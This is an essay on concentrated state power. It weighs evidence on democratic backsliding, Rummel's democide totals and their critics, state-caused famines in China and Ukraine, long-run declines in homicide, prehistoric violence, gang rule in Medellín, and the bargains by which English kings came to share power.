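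The army had not acted with much determination. The head of its special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag members out of the chamber and that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving the order.

Yoon's party at first protected him by boycotting an impeachment vote. A week later, on 14 December, the Assembly impeached him with 204 votes, four more than it needed. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office in April 2025, and the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, won the election in June. In February 2026 a Seoul court found Yoon guilty of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison.

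The clearest difference from El Salvador is that Bukele controlled the legislature before he moved against the courts, so each later step had a majority behind it and at least appeared legal. Yoon lacked a majority and tried to use soldiers instead, against an Assembly with the legal power to overrule him. Bukele also failed when he tried to intimidate lawmakers with soldiers before he had a majority, so skill and national character probably don't fully explain the different outcomes.

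Public opinion also helped Bukele and hurt Yoon. More than 80 per cent of Salvadorans approved of Bukele in most polls, while only about 20 per cent of South Koreans approved of Yoon. Many South Koreans remembered military rule, and thousands gathered outside the Assembly that night. It is hard to tell from two cases which of these factors mattered most. Luck may also have mattered, since Yoon might have succeeded, at least for a while, if soldiers had sealed the building before the members arrived.

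### Whether takeovers are becoming more common

Nord and colleagues found 44 countries moving towards autocracy in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. The 44 countries are home to 3.4 billion people, a record 41 per cent of the world's population. Eighteen countries, with 5 per cent of the population, were becoming more democratic.

The method uses V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1. A decline begins when a country's score drops by more than 0.01 in a year, and the country joins the list if the drops add up to more than 0.1 over several years.

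Sixteen of the 44 countries were already autocracies when their decline began, and soldiers seized power in several others, including Niger and Burkina Faso, so the total is not a count of takeovers by elected leaders. The population figure also depends heavily on a few large countries. India accounts for more than two-fifths of the 3.4 billion people, and the United States, which joined the list this year, for another tenth. Nord and colleagues attribute the US decline to a rapid concentration of power in the presidency under Donald Trump, though they found US elections largely unaffected so far.

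Of the 28 countries that were democracies when their decline began, 15 no longer are. Nord and colleagues conclude that a democracy that starts to decline is more likely to break down than to survive. But the 28 include only countries still in decline, so they leave out those that recovered, such as South Korea. The count is also biased in the other direction, because eight of the 13 surviving democracies joined the list only this year or last and may yet break down.

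Little and Meng doubt that the world as a whole has become less democratic, because the evidence comes mostly from experts' opinions. They looked instead at facts that need little judgement. Ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, though they should be losing fewer if leaders everywhere were entrenching themselves. The winners' share of the vote in presidential elections has, if anything, fallen. Attempts to evade term limits show no clear trend. More journalists are in prison than in 2000, but murders of journalists have fallen since about 2008.

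News about failing democracies may have made V-Dem's experts gloomier. V-Dem's statistical model can correct for one expert who is stricter than the others, but it can't easily detect a change if they all become stricter at the same time.

V-Dem's researchers replied that today's leaders avoid the crude methods that such facts would reveal. The case of El Salvador partly supports this. Bukele's 85 per cent vote share would show up in Little and Meng's data, but the dismissal of the constitutional judges would not.

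Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, also looked for signs that V-Dem's experts had become more pessimistic in general. If they had, scores should have fallen almost everywhere. But between 2012 and 2022 scores fell clearly in 32 countries, rose clearly in 11 and did not change significantly in more than 100. Experts can also revise their past ratings. Fewer than 1.4 per cent did so for any of the variables examined, and their revisions were not consistently more negative.

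The evidence from revisions is weaker than it looks, because an expert could judge the current year too harshly without changing any earlier rating. Knutsen and colleagues accept that this bias is difficult to test directly. But they also found serious gaps in Little and Meng's data. In Little and Meng's index, 43 per cent of the yearly country scores were missing at least a quarter of the indicators.

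*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) combined the two approaches by using observable facts to predict the experts' scores. The predicted scores declined, but later and by less than some of the original indices. The average country declined modestly at most.

The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. V-Dem's best-known finding, that democracy has fallen back to its 1978 level, uses an average weighted by population. If every country counts equally, the average is back at its 1995 level, 10 per cent below its 2012 peak. Little and Meng accept that democracy has declined in Hungary and Venezuela. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), they wrote that everyone in the debate agrees it is declining in at least some countries. The data in this exchange ended by 2022, so they cannot show how much of the decline since then is real.

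## Mass killing and famine under governments

A government without limits can also kill the people it rules. In *20th Century Democide*, the political scientist R. J. Rummel argued that this is the worst danger of concentrated power. He estimated that governments murdered nearly 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, more than four times the 38.5 million who died in battle.

### What Rummel counted

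Rummel called such killings *democide*. The word covers genocide, massacres, political executions and the indiscriminate bombing of cities. It also covers deaths that officials caused through reckless disregard for life, for example in labour camps or in a famine they knowingly made worse. It excludes deaths in battle and civilian deaths in attacks on military targets. Rummel counted rebels and warlords who ran a territory as governments.

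Few governments keep honest records of whom they murder, so Rummel collected more than 8,100 estimates from over a thousand sources. He split each case into smaller parts and gave each part a low, middle and high figure. When two sets of estimates disagreed, he usually kept the lowest low and the highest high, and averaged the two middle figures. In his own example, one set of estimates for a year's deaths in labour camps was 1, 2 and 4.6 million, and another was 0.85, 2.5 and 3.5 million. He combined them into 0.85, 2.25 and 4.6 million. The total of 170 million is the sum of the middle figures, and he thought the true number could conceivably be near 360 million.

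By this count the Soviet Union killed about 62 million people, Communist China 35 million and Nazi Germany 21 million. Murders by democracies made up about 1 per cent of all deaths from democide and war, and most of the victims were foreigners, such as the German and Japanese civilians killed by Allied bombing. Rummel's ranges of estimates for democratic, authoritarian and totalitarian governments did not overlap, with democracies lowest and totalitarian governments highest. He concluded that "Power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely." In a free country, he argued, parties, churches, unions and the press pull the elite in different directions, and somebody is likely to leak a plan for mass murder.

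In *Reevaluated democide totals for 20th C. and China* (2005), Rummel raised his estimate of the number of people killed by governments in the twentieth century from 174 million to 262 million. He added 38 million for China's famine and 50 million for European colonies. He had previously left out the famine because he believed that officials had misled Mao Zedong about the harvest, and that Mao changed course when he learned the truth. A biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday persuaded him that Mao had known from the beginning and did not care. This change in his view of what Mao knew raised the earlier world total by more than a fifth.

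The colonial addition is less reliable. Rummel began it with Leopold's Congo, for which he accepted a figure of 10 million murders. Modern estimates of the fall in the Congo's population range from 1.2 million to 10 million, according to the encyclopedia article *Atrocities in the Congo Free State*, and epidemics and fewer births account for part of that fall. Leopold's rule also began fifteen years before the twentieth century.

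### Objections to the total and to the theory

The genocide scholar Barbara Harff, in *The Comparative Analysis of Mass Atrocities and Genocide* (2017), admired Rummel's work but thought his numbers were almost always towards the high end of the guesses. Rummel held that the Khmer Rouge, the communists who ruled Cambodia from 1975, murdered over 31 per cent of the population in less than four years. Harff had also used high figures for Cambodia, 1.9 to 3 million dead out of about 7 million people. She lowered them after finding a CIA demographic study that suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million, or less than a fifth of the population.

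A more damaging criticism concerns Rummel's method. Dulić (2004), in *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, checked Rummel's figures for communist Yugoslavia against demographic research and found the middle estimates much too high. Many of the sources were hearsay or the work of highly biased writers. Rummel assumed that overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out, but overestimates can be much larger. If a government killed 100,000 people, its apologists can claim no fewer than zero, while its enemies can claim a million, and the average of those two figures is five times the true toll. In *A Reply to Rummel*, Dulić complained that Rummel's response had avoided the question of sources. Yugoslavia is a small part of the world total, so the criticism matters most if Rummel used similar sources for larger countries.

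The Soviet labour camps are probably the most important such case. Rummel thought almost 40 million people had died in them over some 70 years. Soviet archives, which opened to historians around the time he published, record roughly 1.5 to 1.7 million deaths from 1930 to 1953, when the camps were at their largest. The records miss some deaths, including those of dying prisoners whom the camps released. But even if the true number were five times higher, Rummel's figure would be far too large.

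Harff also objected to the theory. She thinks a government's power makes mass murder possible but doesn't explain why some powerful governments commit it and others don't. Saudi Arabia is one of the most authoritarian states in the world, yet its executions number only in the hundreds. Democratic Sri Lanka sent out military squads in 1989 and 1990 that killed between 13,000 and 30,000 members and suspected supporters of a rebel party. Harff's statistics still support a weaker version of Rummel's claim. When a state broke down and other risk factors were present, an autocracy was three and a half times as likely as a democracy to commit genocide or political mass murder.

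Colonies are a harder problem for Rummel, because Belgium and France were about as democratic as any country when their agents and companies were killing Africans. He answered that Leopold had absolute power over the Congo and that Belgium had nothing to do with it. This is fair about Leopold, but it changes the theory. People are protected by their own ability to hold a government to account, and a government can be accountable to its voters while having unlimited power over a colony.

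### The Uppsala figures

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research project, counts a much narrower range of deaths. It defines *one-sided violence* as the use of armed force against civilians by a government or an organised group that causes at least 25 deaths in a year. The count leaves out killings in custody, and researchers generally take the lower figure when they cannot tell which source is more reliable (Pettersson 2026, *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook*). Most of the deaths that Rummel attributed to Stalin would not qualify, because the victims starved or died in a camp.

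*Millions have died in conflicts since the Cold War* (Our World in Data, 2024) counts about 1.3 million deaths on this definition from 1989 to 2025. That is about 35,000 a year, while Rummel's original total works out at 1.9 million a year. The two counts cover different years and different kinds of death, so the gap does not discredit Rummel. Governments may also have become much less murderous since Stalin and Mao, but the counts are too different to show by how much.

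Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports about 76,500 deaths from one-sided violence in 2025, up from 14,200 in 2024 and the most since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The main reason for the increase was a massacre in the Sudanese city of El Fasher, where paramilitaries killed tens of thousands of civilians after capturing the city in October. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad 2026) attributes almost 5,900 of the year's deaths, or about 8 per cent, to governments. Many of those deaths were in Tanzania after its election.

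That 8 per cent probably understates what states did. *The uncounted dead* (2025) uses cases from Sri Lanka and Ethiopia to argue that Uppsala's rules favour governments. When a government shells or bombs civilians, Uppsala's researchers tend to record the deaths as a by-product of battle. Armed groups seldom have aircraft or heavy artillery, so this mostly lowers the count for states.

Sudan also shows how hard it can be to classify an armed group as state or non-state. The Rapid Support Forces, which led the attack on El Fasher, grew out of the Janjaweed, militias that Sudan's government had used against civilians in Darfur from 2003. The group's killings in 2025 count as non-state because it was by then at war with the army. A government that uses outside armed groups gives up part of its monopoly on violence and may not regain it.

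### China's famine and a quota that could not bend

Hunger has killed far more people than massacres like El Fasher, but it is harder to tell what rulers intended. They may have wanted people to starve, known that people were starving but had other priorities, or failed to find out in time.

Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in China's famine of 1959 to 1961. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, found that after the state had taken its share, the countryside as a whole still had almost three times the food it needed to prevent mass death. They also found that during the famine, but in no other years, more people died in regions that grew more food per head.

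The proposed explanation is how the government collected grain. It set each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions. An example with invented numbers shows why this was dangerous. Suppose a person needs 200 kilograms of grain a year to work well and 130 to survive, and the state plans to take anything above 200 kilograms per person.

| | Expected harvest per person | Quota | Actual harvest, 20% lower | Left to eat |
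|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productive region | 400 | 200 | 320 | 120 |
| Poorer region | 250 | 50 | 200 | 150 |

The productive region starves although it grew far more than the other. If the two regions have equal populations, the average is 135 kilograms per person, which is enough to live on.

Official harvest figures from these years are unreliable because local officials exaggerated them. Meng and colleagues therefore estimated harvests from weather, soil and other data that nobody had a reason to falsify. To measure deaths in each county, they used the number of people born around the time of the famine who were still alive in 1990. They calculated that the rigid quotas account for 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths. Because the total is uncertain, that could be anywhere from 5 to 19 million people.

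A famine like this can happen without anyone wanting it. Officials who feared punishment for missing their targets reported harvests that did not exist. The government had also made these false reports deadlier by banning private grain stores and food markets and stopping peasants from leaving, so a village that lost its grain had no other way to eat. Better information might have saved many people in late 1959. Ignorance is a weaker excuse for later deaths, since mortality peaked in the spring of 1960 and the famine lasted into 1961. If Chang and Halliday are right about Mao, his indifference explains much of what quotas do not, but we cannot tell from regional statistics what he knew.

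### Ukraine's famine and ethnic bias

The Soviet famine of 1932–33 also followed state grain collection. Meng and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 6.5 million people died across the Soviet Union, and demographers have mostly put the deaths in Ukraine at between 2.6 and 3.9 million. *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) found that Ukraine had produced enough food in 1932 to avoid a famine.

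The pattern of deaths in the Soviet famine differed from China's. Mortality was unrelated to a region's food production, but it rose with the share of ethnic Ukrainians in the population. This was true even outside Ukraine, so neither Ukraine's harvest nor its republican government can fully explain it. The state also took more grain where more Ukrainians lived, and had planned to do so. A rigid formula that treated everyone alike would not produce this pattern.

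In the 2021 version of the study, Markevich and colleagues estimated that bias against Ukrainians explains up to 92 per cent of the famine deaths in Ukraine, and 77 per cent in Ukraine, Russia and Belarus together. About half of the effect came through grain collection. Restrictions on movement increased mortality.

These findings are strong evidence that the government didn't simply misjudge the harvest, but they don't establish why it treated Ukrainians worse. An earlier paper, *The Political Economic Causes of the Soviet Great Famine, 1932–33*, found that in Ukrainian areas more people died where peasants had resisted the regime, and where political loyalty to it was stronger. The link with resistance suggests that Stalin's government was punishing or weakening people it saw as a threat. Loyalty probably mattered because loyal local officials carried out orders to take the grain. Historians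 still disagree about whether the government meant to destroy the Ukrainian nation or to break its resistance without caring how many died, and the death rates would look much the same either way.

### Whether mass killing served the rulers

Rulers sometimes kill their own taxpayers, which Olson's stationary bandit should avoid doing. In *Final Solutions* (2004), the political scientist Benjamin Valentino argued that a small group of leaders usually chooses mass killing as a means to another goal, after milder methods have failed or seem impractical. Guerrilla war is the clearest case. Guerrillas depend on civilians for food and shelter, so an army that cannot find the fighters may attack the villages. Research by Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay, which Harff cites, found that mass killing was most likely in civil wars where the regime faced a major armed challenge.

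On this account, killing can help rulers stay in power. Hafez al-Assad's government in Syria killed some 30,000 members of the Muslim Brotherhood and other civilians in 1981 and 1982, and his family stayed in power for four more decades. Stalin ruled for twenty years after the Ukrainian famine. Mao remained party chairman until his death in 1976, although according to Chang and Halliday, a meeting of 7,000 party members had overruled him when he wanted to take even more food.

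Such cases are weaker evidence than they look. No one can observe what would have happened to Assad if he had killed fewer people. Comparing how long murderous rulers and other rulers stayed in power would not help much either, because rulers often kill when they are already in danger.

Harff puts more weight on ideology. She found that governments whose doctrine excluded some group of people were more likely to commit mass murder. She also points out that the highest death tolls on Rummel's list, in the Soviet Union, China, Nazi Germany and Cambodia, came from attempts to remake society according to a doctrine. Some of these governments weakened themselves. Nazi Germany let millions of Soviet prisoners of war die, mostly of hunger and disease, although its factories were short of workers. The Khmer Rouge killed many of their own loyal officials, attacked a much stronger Vietnam, and lost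 the capital to a Vietnamese invasion in January 1979. In Rwanda, government troops and militias spent about a hundred days killing Tutsi and moderate Hutu while a rebel army advanced. The rebels took over the government in July 1994, according to *FPR*, UCDP's profile of their movement.

The strategic and ideological explanations overlap. In Valentino's account, leaders kill for a purpose, and that purpose, or their idea of who the enemy is, can come from a doctrine. A purely strategic ruler ought to spare useful supporters and stop killing once the danger has passed, and the Khmer Rouge did neither. Their purges could still have had a strategic motive, since dictators often lose power to their own allies. The strategic account probably best explains killing in counter-insurgency, where the threat was real and outsiders could see it. It explains much less about why the Khmer Rouge killed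 people for wearing glasses or speaking French.

Mass killing usually destroyed wealth, and it did not depend on rulers gaining money. If they benefited, it was by staying in office or carrying out a plan they believed in.

### Deaths from states, wars and armed groups

Rummel's claim that governments murdered more people than died in battle survives a large correction. If his original total were twice the true figure, 85 million murders would still be more than double the battle deaths. The Uppsala data give a different picture of the period since the Cold War:

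| | Deaths, 1989–2025 | Deaths, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting that involved at least one state | 2.6 million | 153,000 |
| One-sided violence by states or armed groups | 1.3 million | 76,500 |
| Fighting between non-state groups | 400,000 | 14,500 |

About 510,000 of the 2.6 million died in wars between states. Most of the others died in civil wars, where a government was fighting to keep its monopoly on violence or had lost it in part of the country.

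The table is not a reliable ranking of dangers. Our World in Data notes that it leaves out deaths from hunger and disease that result from fighting, which can be far more numerous. War is also hard to separate from murder by governments. Rummel observed that most democide happens during or just after a war or revolution, and much of the Nazi killing took place in countries that Germany had invaded.

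The last row is even weaker evidence about life without a state, because much of the fighting between non-state groups takes place in countries such as Mexico and Nigeria, which have governments, armies and courts. The row also excludes ordinary murder. Almost everyone now lives under some government, so governments could cause most of the deaths counted even if they made each person safer. Comparing life with and without a state requires death rates for people in both conditions and an estimate of the killings and famines that governments prevented, which no count of the dead includes.

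## When a monopoly on violence protects the people under it

Thomas Hobbes thought people without a state would be so dangerous to one another that almost any ruler would be an improvement. In *Leviathan* he began by observing that people are roughly equal in their ability to kill, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by surprise or with help. Two people who want the same thing therefore have reason to fear each other, and each may attack first to be safe. Even someone content with a small farm has to think this way. Nobody builds or plants much, because somebody else may take it. Hobbes concluded that everyone would be safer if they all gave up using force and authorised one ruler or assembly to use it for them.

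Hobbes wrote during England's civil wars and knew that rulers abuse their power, but he argued that the worst a government does to its people is hardly noticeable beside the miseries of civil war. He also thought that a king could not be rich if his subjects were poor, much as Olson later argued about bandits. John Locke replied that it makes no sense to escape from polecats and foxes by letting a lion eat you, since a ruler with an army can do far more harm than a neighbour. They disagreed partly about how dangerous life is with and without a state, and researchers have tried to measure both.

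### Murder in Europe since the Middle Ages

Much of the long-run evidence for Hobbes comes from European court records. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner 2003) collects about 390 estimates of homicide rates from before national statistics existed. In 1278, for example, royal judges in London recorded 145 killings from the 25 years since their last visit. London had about 40,000 people, so this was roughly 15 a year per 100,000.

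The average of all the estimates fell from 32 per 100,000 in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries to 1.4 in the twentieth. The timing differed between regions:

| Killings per 100,000 people a year | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 23 | 47 | no data | 56 |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 21 | 47 |
| 1750–1799 | 1 | 4 | 0.7 | 9 |
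| 1875–1899 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

These numbers are rough, and the medieval Italian figure comes from fewer than five estimates. Our World in Data's *Homicide rates across Western Europe* (2026) plots a later version of the series with each estimate at the midpoint of its period, which makes the trend look more precise than it is. But the known errors are too small to explain such a large fall. Modern medicine saves many people who would once have died of their wounds. In New York in the mid-nineteenth century, about half of homicide victims lived for more than a day, and modern doctors could probably have saved most of them. Better medicine might therefore halve the murder rate, but the European rate fell by a factor of ten to fifty, mostly before medicine could make much difference. Gaps in the court records probably make the fall look smaller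 than it was. In Amsterdam, perhaps as few as one killing in ten led to a trial, so medieval rates based on trials are likely too low.

The sociologist Norbert Elias had proposed an explanation in the 1930s. As kings took control of organised force, nobles who had lived by fighting had to succeed at court instead. Trade also made people depend more on one another. Both changes rewarded self-control, and the nobles' new manners gradually spread to the rest of society.

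Records of who committed the violence partly fit this account. Venice had courts and police, but the nobles ran them. Between 1324 and 1406, nobles were about 4 per cent of the city's population but 22 per cent of recorded offenders for assault and 20 per cent for rape. They seem to have attacked people of lower rank more often than those people attacked them. In northern Europe the upper classes probably gave up violence earlier than other people, so ordinary people may have gained a good deal from states that could restrain the powerful.

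Eisner thinks that trust in the state did more to reduce killings than its power to coerce, because the most heavily policed places were not the first to become peaceful. Italian cities had between one police officer for every 145 inhabitants and one for every 800, yet Italy remained violent into the nineteenth century. Killings fell early in England, which had a small bureaucracy and few soldiers, and in the Dutch provinces, which formed only a loose union. Eisner also considers Protestantism, individualism and the declining importance of honour, which had obliged men to answer insults with a knife. *Modernity Strikes Back?*, a later paper by Eisner, again favours a cultural explanation, this time for the rise in violence across the West between 1960 and 1990, when Western states still had their monopolies on force.

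The monopoly probably still mattered. In the late Middle Ages, many people regarded private revenge as a proper response to a killing. During the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, judges on the continent took over such cases from families. The courts had to exist before people could come to trust them. But the Italian evidence suggests that a large police force does little good where people regard the state as an enemy.

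Homicide rates also leave out wars and most killing by governments. GiveWell (2015) calculated that the two world wars and the regimes of Stalin and Mao caused about 50 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year worldwide, averaged over the twentieth century. That was enough to cancel out the benefit of Europe's falling murder rate.

### Violence in stateless societies

Medieval Europe had kings and courts, so it cannot show what life is like without a state. The psychologist Steven Pinker examined violence in stateless societies in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). According to his figures, summarised in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Long Peace*, 15 per cent of prehistoric skeletons had signs of violent injury, and more recent stateless societies lost an average of 524 people per 100,000 a year to war. Germany lost 144 per 100,000 a year in the twentieth century, despite fighting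 in two world wars.

Archaeologists and anthropologists objected strongly. Ferguson (2013), in *Pinker's List*, cut the 21 prehistoric cases behind the 15 per cent to 14 by removing three duplicates, three cases with only one violent death each, and one with none. Some of these cuts do little to weaken Hobbes's argument. A single killing cannot establish that there was a war, which was Ferguson's concern, but it is still a violent death, and leaving out a cemetery with no violent deaths raises the average. Ferguson's more serious objection is that the remaining cases are unusually violent. They include Crow Creek in South Dakota, where attackers massacred about 60 per cent of a village in the fourteenth century.

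Both sides cite a large study by José María Gómez and colleagues (2016). In Scientific American's *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*, Ferguson emphasises its finding that killings made up only about 2 per cent of deaths in some early populations. Pinker (2022), in *A 2022 Update on Rates of Prestate Violence*, cites it as confirming that stateless societies were more violent than states. He also accepts lower figures than his original ones, from a review by Thomson and Halstead, in *Violence Before Agriculture*. They separated hunter-gatherers from farmers:

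| | Violent deaths per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherers, from anthropologists' reports | 124 |
| People before agriculture, from skeletons | 103 |
| Small-scale farmers, from anthropologists' reports | 595 |
| Early farmers without states, from skeletons | 277 |
| Twentieth century | 75 |
| Twenty-first century so far | 8 |

Thomson and Halstead warn that all the early figures are very unreliable. Only 154 of the skeletons they used are more than 14,000 years old, and they had to guess how many killings left no mark on the bones. They think the gap between hunter-gatherers and the twentieth century might disappear if twentieth-century victims had received no better medical care than hunter-gatherers did.

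Hobbes's argument looks weak for hunter-gatherers. Works in Progress' *The prehistoric psychopath* argues that they could normally live together peacefully without a state. Olson's reasoning makes this plausible, since a small band can keep the peace by agreement, and people who own little can also walk away from a quarrel. Farmers have stored food worth stealing and cannot easily leave their fields, and their much higher rates of violent death are better evidence for Hobbes.

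Even so, comparing those farmers with modern people doesn't isolate the effect of the state, because modern people are also far richer and have better medicine. A better comparison would be between farmers just before and just after they came under a state. In *Unraveling the evidence about violence among very early humans*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky was unconvinced that violent deaths fell when that happened.

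The Scientific American article *Steven Pinker* describes a different objection from the anthropologists Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt. They argued that deaths per 100,000 are misleading because larger populations tend to lose a smaller share of their people in war. After accounting for population size, they found stateless groups no more violent than states. Their method may be a good way to compare how aggressive people are. But the death rate per 100,000 is more useful for judging whether a state would make someone safer, because it measures a person's chance of being killed.

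### Skeletons from the first states

The ancient Middle East allows a more direct comparison, because people there lived through the formation of some of the first states. In *Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE*, Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak (2023) used data on 3,539 skeletons of people aged 15 or over. They counted weapon wounds and skull injuries above the line where a hat brim would sit, since falls usually injure the head below it. About 9 per cent of the skeletons had such injuries. The method misses stab wounds that touched no bone, and it includes people who survived their injuries.

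Violence was most common between about 4500 and 3300 BCE, when the first cities and weakly organised "proto-states" appeared. It then fell during the Early and Middle Bronze Ages, up to about 1550 BCE, as states acquired written laws, courts and professional armies. Drought, population and new weapons did not explain the fall. People seem to have become safer even though inequality was rising at the time.

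This supports Hobbes only in part. Violence had also been low in the Neolithic period, before states existed, and in the researchers' preferred model it was lower then than in the Early Bronze Age. States may therefore have curbed violence that came with crowded cities and the first attempts at government. The data are also thin for Mesopotamia, where some of the earliest cities arose. Only 12 of the skeletons from the violent period come from there, and two-thirds of the whole sample comes from Turkey.

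Baten and colleagues report that violence rose again after 1550 BCE, amid drought, the collapse of several states and then the expansion of empires such as Assyria, which deported whole populations. This second rise is less certain, because only 65 skeletons date from the Late Bronze Age and, in the preferred model, the Iron Age was no more violent than the Early Bronze Age.

They also suggest that Mesopotamian kings kept the peace at home partly by directing violence at their neighbours. Injuries were found on 18.6 per cent of skeletons from Iran, compared with 6.3 per cent of those from Mesopotamia. Royal inscriptions describe campaigns along the eastern border, but nearly all the Iranian skeletons come from before or after the Bronze Age, so they cannot show what those campaigns did to people there.

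### Gangs and city government in Medellín

In Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city, residents can turn to either the state or armed gangs for protection. For *Gang rule* (2024), Blattman, Duncan and colleagues interviewed members of 79 criminal groups and surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses. The city has a professional bureaucracy, ample tax revenue and about as many police per person as Los Angeles. It also has about 350 neighbourhood gangs, called *combos*, many of which stop fights, punish thieves and collect debts. In 31 per cent of low- and middle-income neighbourhoods, people said the gang dealt with such problems more often than the state did.

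Households that pay for the gang's protection typically pay about $1 a week, and businesses about $2. The business fee is about 3 per cent of profits, while city taxes take about 6 per cent. Only 27 per cent of businesses thought the gang's fees were too high, while 54 per cent thought the city's taxes were. But 89 per cent disapproved of the fees, and about half of respondents said that refusing to pay would lead to threats or assault. Residents have almost no say in how a gang rules. Even so, only 46 per cent agreed that their neighbourhood would be better off without the gang, and some feared what might replace it.

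The boundary changes of 1987 brought the state closer to some residents but did not push the gangs out. Three decades later, being 400 metres closer to police and municipal offices had made the state slightly easier to reach, but had also increased gang rule by 23 per cent. Near profitable drug markets, as the state and the gang both did more, residents' opinion of both fell.

The city also tried sending in more non-police staff, in an experiment that Blattman, Duncan and colleagues helped to design (*State-Building in the City*, 2026). In 40 of 80 small areas, the city increased the presence of these staff at least tenfold for 20 months. On average, residents barely noticed, and they did not come to trust the state more or feel better protected by it.

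The results depended on whether the state or the gangs were stronger at the start. Where the state already did most of the governing, its legitimacy rose by roughly 10 per cent, and reports of fights and disorder fell by 40 per cent. Where gangs were stronger, nothing improved, apparently because officials there did not deliver what they had promised. Blattman and colleagues had expected the reverse. They suggest that people in areas the state had neglected may have been less organised and so less able to hold officials to account. The difference comes from comparing small groups within a single experiment, so the experiment needs repeating elsewhere. The result fits Blanton and Fargher's finding that states provided more when they depended on ordinary taxpayers.

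### Health, schools and relief

Capable states supply many things besides order, including infrastructure, which Medellín's gangs almost never provide. Public health is probably the most valuable. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, more than Rummel's highest total for murder by governments. The World Health Organization and national governments ended its natural spread in 1977. Governments can do this work more easily where they control the territory. Polio has lasted longest in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan where armed groups have banned or attacked vaccinators.

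It is harder to say how much governments contributed to the general fall in deaths. David Cutler and Grant Miller (2005) credited clean water with nearly half of the fall in mortality in large American cities in the early twentieth century. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees (2022) re-examined the evidence and found that public water, sewage and milk measures contributed little.

Rulers often had selfish reasons for providing such services. Agustina Paglayan found in *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021) that most countries had expanded primary schooling well before they became democracies. She later argued that many governments did so because rebellions had frightened them and they wanted to teach children obedience. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the government expanded schooling most in the provinces that had rebelled. In Germany, Otto von Bismarck introduced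 sickness insurance in 1883 and old-age pensions in 1889, partly to win workers away from the socialists, whose organisations he had banned. China's Qing emperors kept public granaries and gave out food in bad years. They took this duty seriously, but also knew that hungry peasants might revolt.

These services are evidence against the claim that rulers bend policy to their subjects' detriment, even when the rulers' motives are selfish. A child who learns to read in a school built to teach obedience can still read other things. The motives matter more for predicting who will be left out. A self-interested ruler has reason to look after people who pay taxes, serve in the army or might rebel successfully, and much less reason to look after anyone else. In the 1930s, Stalin's government taught millions of people to read while its grain collectors left Ukrainian villages to starve.

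Self-interest explains some cases less well. Many modern states spend heavily on people with severe disabilities, who have little power to threaten a government and may never pay much tax. Voters may demand this spending because they or their relatives could need the same help. Some officials and rulers also simply want to help. No evidence could disprove a theory that treats every such case as hidden self-interest.

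### Safer subjects and secure rulers

People can be better off under a monopoly on violence than in disorder, even if it serves its holders first. Olson's stationary bandit leaves subjects better off than roving bandits do, though they would do much better under a ruler who took less. Similarly, some villagers in eastern Congo were better off with a militia that taxed them than with no stationary bandit.

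El Salvador is a recent example on a national scale. Under President Bukele, its official murder rate fell by nearly as large a proportion as western Europe's did over several centuries. Salvadorans who support him have good reason to prefer his rule to that of the gangs. But with term limits gone, they have lost much of their power to remove him if he stops protecting them.

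## Why some rulers have shared power

Most of today's democracies were once ruled by kings, landowners or military officers who did not have to face voters. Revolutions removed some of these rulers, but many gave up part of their power while they still commanded the army. They usually did so because they needed something that others could refuse them, or because they feared a revolt.

### England's kings and their creditors

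Kings often had to borrow to pay for wars, but a king with a monopoly on violence is a bad credit risk because no court can make him repay. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes how James I of England borrowed almost £100,000 in London in 1617, for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest but kept the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. They were not repaid until 1628, three years after his death.

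A king who wants to borrow again has some reason to repay. But a king who may lose his throne in this year's war cares little about next year's credit, just as Olson's ruler with a short time horizon seizes his subjects' property. Lenders therefore want rules that bind the king when he most wants to default.

North and Weingast argue that England got such rules after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when William of Orange and his wife Mary replaced James II. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to change taxes or the terms of loans, and it could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against it. In return, Parliament, which represented wealthy people, gave William enough money to fight France. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or from 2–3 per cent of national income to about 40 per cent. The government paid 14 per cent interest on its first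 long-term loans in 1693, but only 3 per cent by the 1730s.

Parliament's motives were no better than the king's. North and Weingast think it refrained from plundering people itself because a favour to any one group now needed the agreement of the Crown, Parliament and the courts.

The interest rates are weaker evidence than they seem. *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution and moved together with Dutch rates. It also found that Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries where property was less secure. *The Financial Development of London in the 17th Century Revisited* (Sussman) found that the interest rate London's city government paid had already fallen by 3.5 percentage points over the seventeenth century, mostly in step with rates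 in Amsterdam. Part of the later fall may therefore have had little to do with Parliament.

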